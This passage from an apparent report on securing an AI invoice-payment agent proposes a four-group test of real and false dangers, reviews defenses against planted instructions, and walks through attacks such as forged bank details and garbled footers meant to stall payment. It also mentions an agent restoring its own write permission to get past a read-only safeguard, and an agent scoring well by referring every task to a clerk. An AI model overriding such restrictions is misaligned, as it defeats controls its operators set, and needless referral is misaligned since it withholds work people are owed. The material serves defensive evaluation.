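A company can test its agent on four groups of tasks that present real and false dangers in familiar and unfamiliar ways. For both real and false dangers, the facts stay the same and only the presentation changes.

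| | Familiar presentation | Unfamiliar presentation |
|---|---|---|
| **False danger** | A correct invoice with an unfounded compliance notice in ordinary wording. The agent should pay. | The same invoice and notice in a rare script and an odd layout. The agent should pay. |
| **Real danger** | A thief's bank details in an ordinary email. The agent should not use them. | The same details in a rare script and an odd layout. The agent should not use them. |

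Some of the tasks in the top row should contain no warning, as in the experiment on novelty proposed earlier. A safe task counts as complete only if the right supplier is paid before the deadline, and a dangerous one counts as handled only if the thief gets no money and the agent reports the problem. The results should also list how many questions the agent asked and how long they took, since an agent could otherwise score well by referring every task to a clerk.

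With about 200 tasks per group, the margin of error for a success rate of around 85% would be about five percentage points, compared with about 14 points with 24 tasks. Attackers should be able to adapt separately to each group, using only the feedback a real outsider would get, and the final score should come from tasks they haven't seen.

The company should report the result for the worst group as well as the average. An agent that correctly handles 98%, 97%, 96% and 25% of the tasks in the four groups averages 79%, but an attacker can exploit its weakness in the last group three times out of four. An agent that scores 80%, 78%, 79% and 77% averages 78.5% and has no weakness that large. In Ma and colleagues' results, PIGuard's figure was 28.0% overall but 54.2% on the vaguest tasks. When the groups are small, the worst result is partly bad luck, so the company should repeat the test on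 that group with new tasks.

Existing tests cover parts of this design. AgentAbstain pairs tasks an agent should do with tasks it should decline, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian match some hazardous requests with authorized ones, but neither test varies how familiar the same facts look. Russinovich rejects any version of CounterSteer that gains security by making the model stop acting, and other tests of defenses could copy this safeguard.

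The same pairs can also be used for training. Singh and colleagues built 4,000 pairs of original and changed command-line tasks, and training on them helped a model handle new changes. It also helped to have the model state the purpose of each action, such as inspecting or diagnosing, but rewarding it for these steps had limited effect.

Their pairs contain no attacker and no danger, so training on them alone could teach an agent to remove restrictions it should respect. In one example, a folder has become read-only, and the agent may succeed by restoring its own write permission. In a company's payment system, such a restriction might be a deliberate safeguard. The training set also needs matching cases in which the agent should respect the obstacle. The image detectors described earlier resisted both directions of attack only when trained on both. The same may be true of agents, but none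 of these studies trained an agent on all four groups.

### The redesigned invoice agent

The evidence for each part of the design varies widely.

| Part of the design | Evidence | Did attackers adapt to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing risk against consequences | Tested on outdated memories | No |
| Minimum risk for certain actions | Argued for only | – |
| Classes of reversibility | Tested on recorded runs | No |
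| Controlling actions and tracing values to their source | Tested on planted instructions | Yes |
| Checking an untrusted warning before obeying it | Small tests on false warnings | No, but one test forged the source labels |
| Pausing one action through outside software | Tested on 144 simulated tasks | No |
| Limits for each supplier, random spot checks | Argued for only | – |
| Treating refusals as unfinished checks | Argued for, based on how the software behaves | – |
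| Training on paired environments | Tested on harmless changes | No |
| Testing all four groups | Argued for only | – |

Suppose the saboteur adds a garbled footer to 50 genuine invoices. The agent opens each in its own conversation and files it without delay. The footer raises the estimated risk to 5%, so the agent compares the account, amount and order number with the company's records. At the error rate assumed earlier, the check wrongly flags two or three invoices, which go to the clerk. The agent pays the rest, whereas the original agent would have set aside all 50.

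The thief then sends an ordinary-looking email with new bank details. The minimum risk triggers a check regardless of the novelty score, so the clerk calls the phone number on file. The supplier knows nothing about a new account, so the clerk rejects the change. The agent pays the next bill to the old account.

The design works less well for a supplier's first invoice, because the company has no records to check it against. A saboteur can delay the invoice by raising doubts that take an employee time to resolve. A thief can pose as the new supplier from the start, so that the first account number on file is the thief's.
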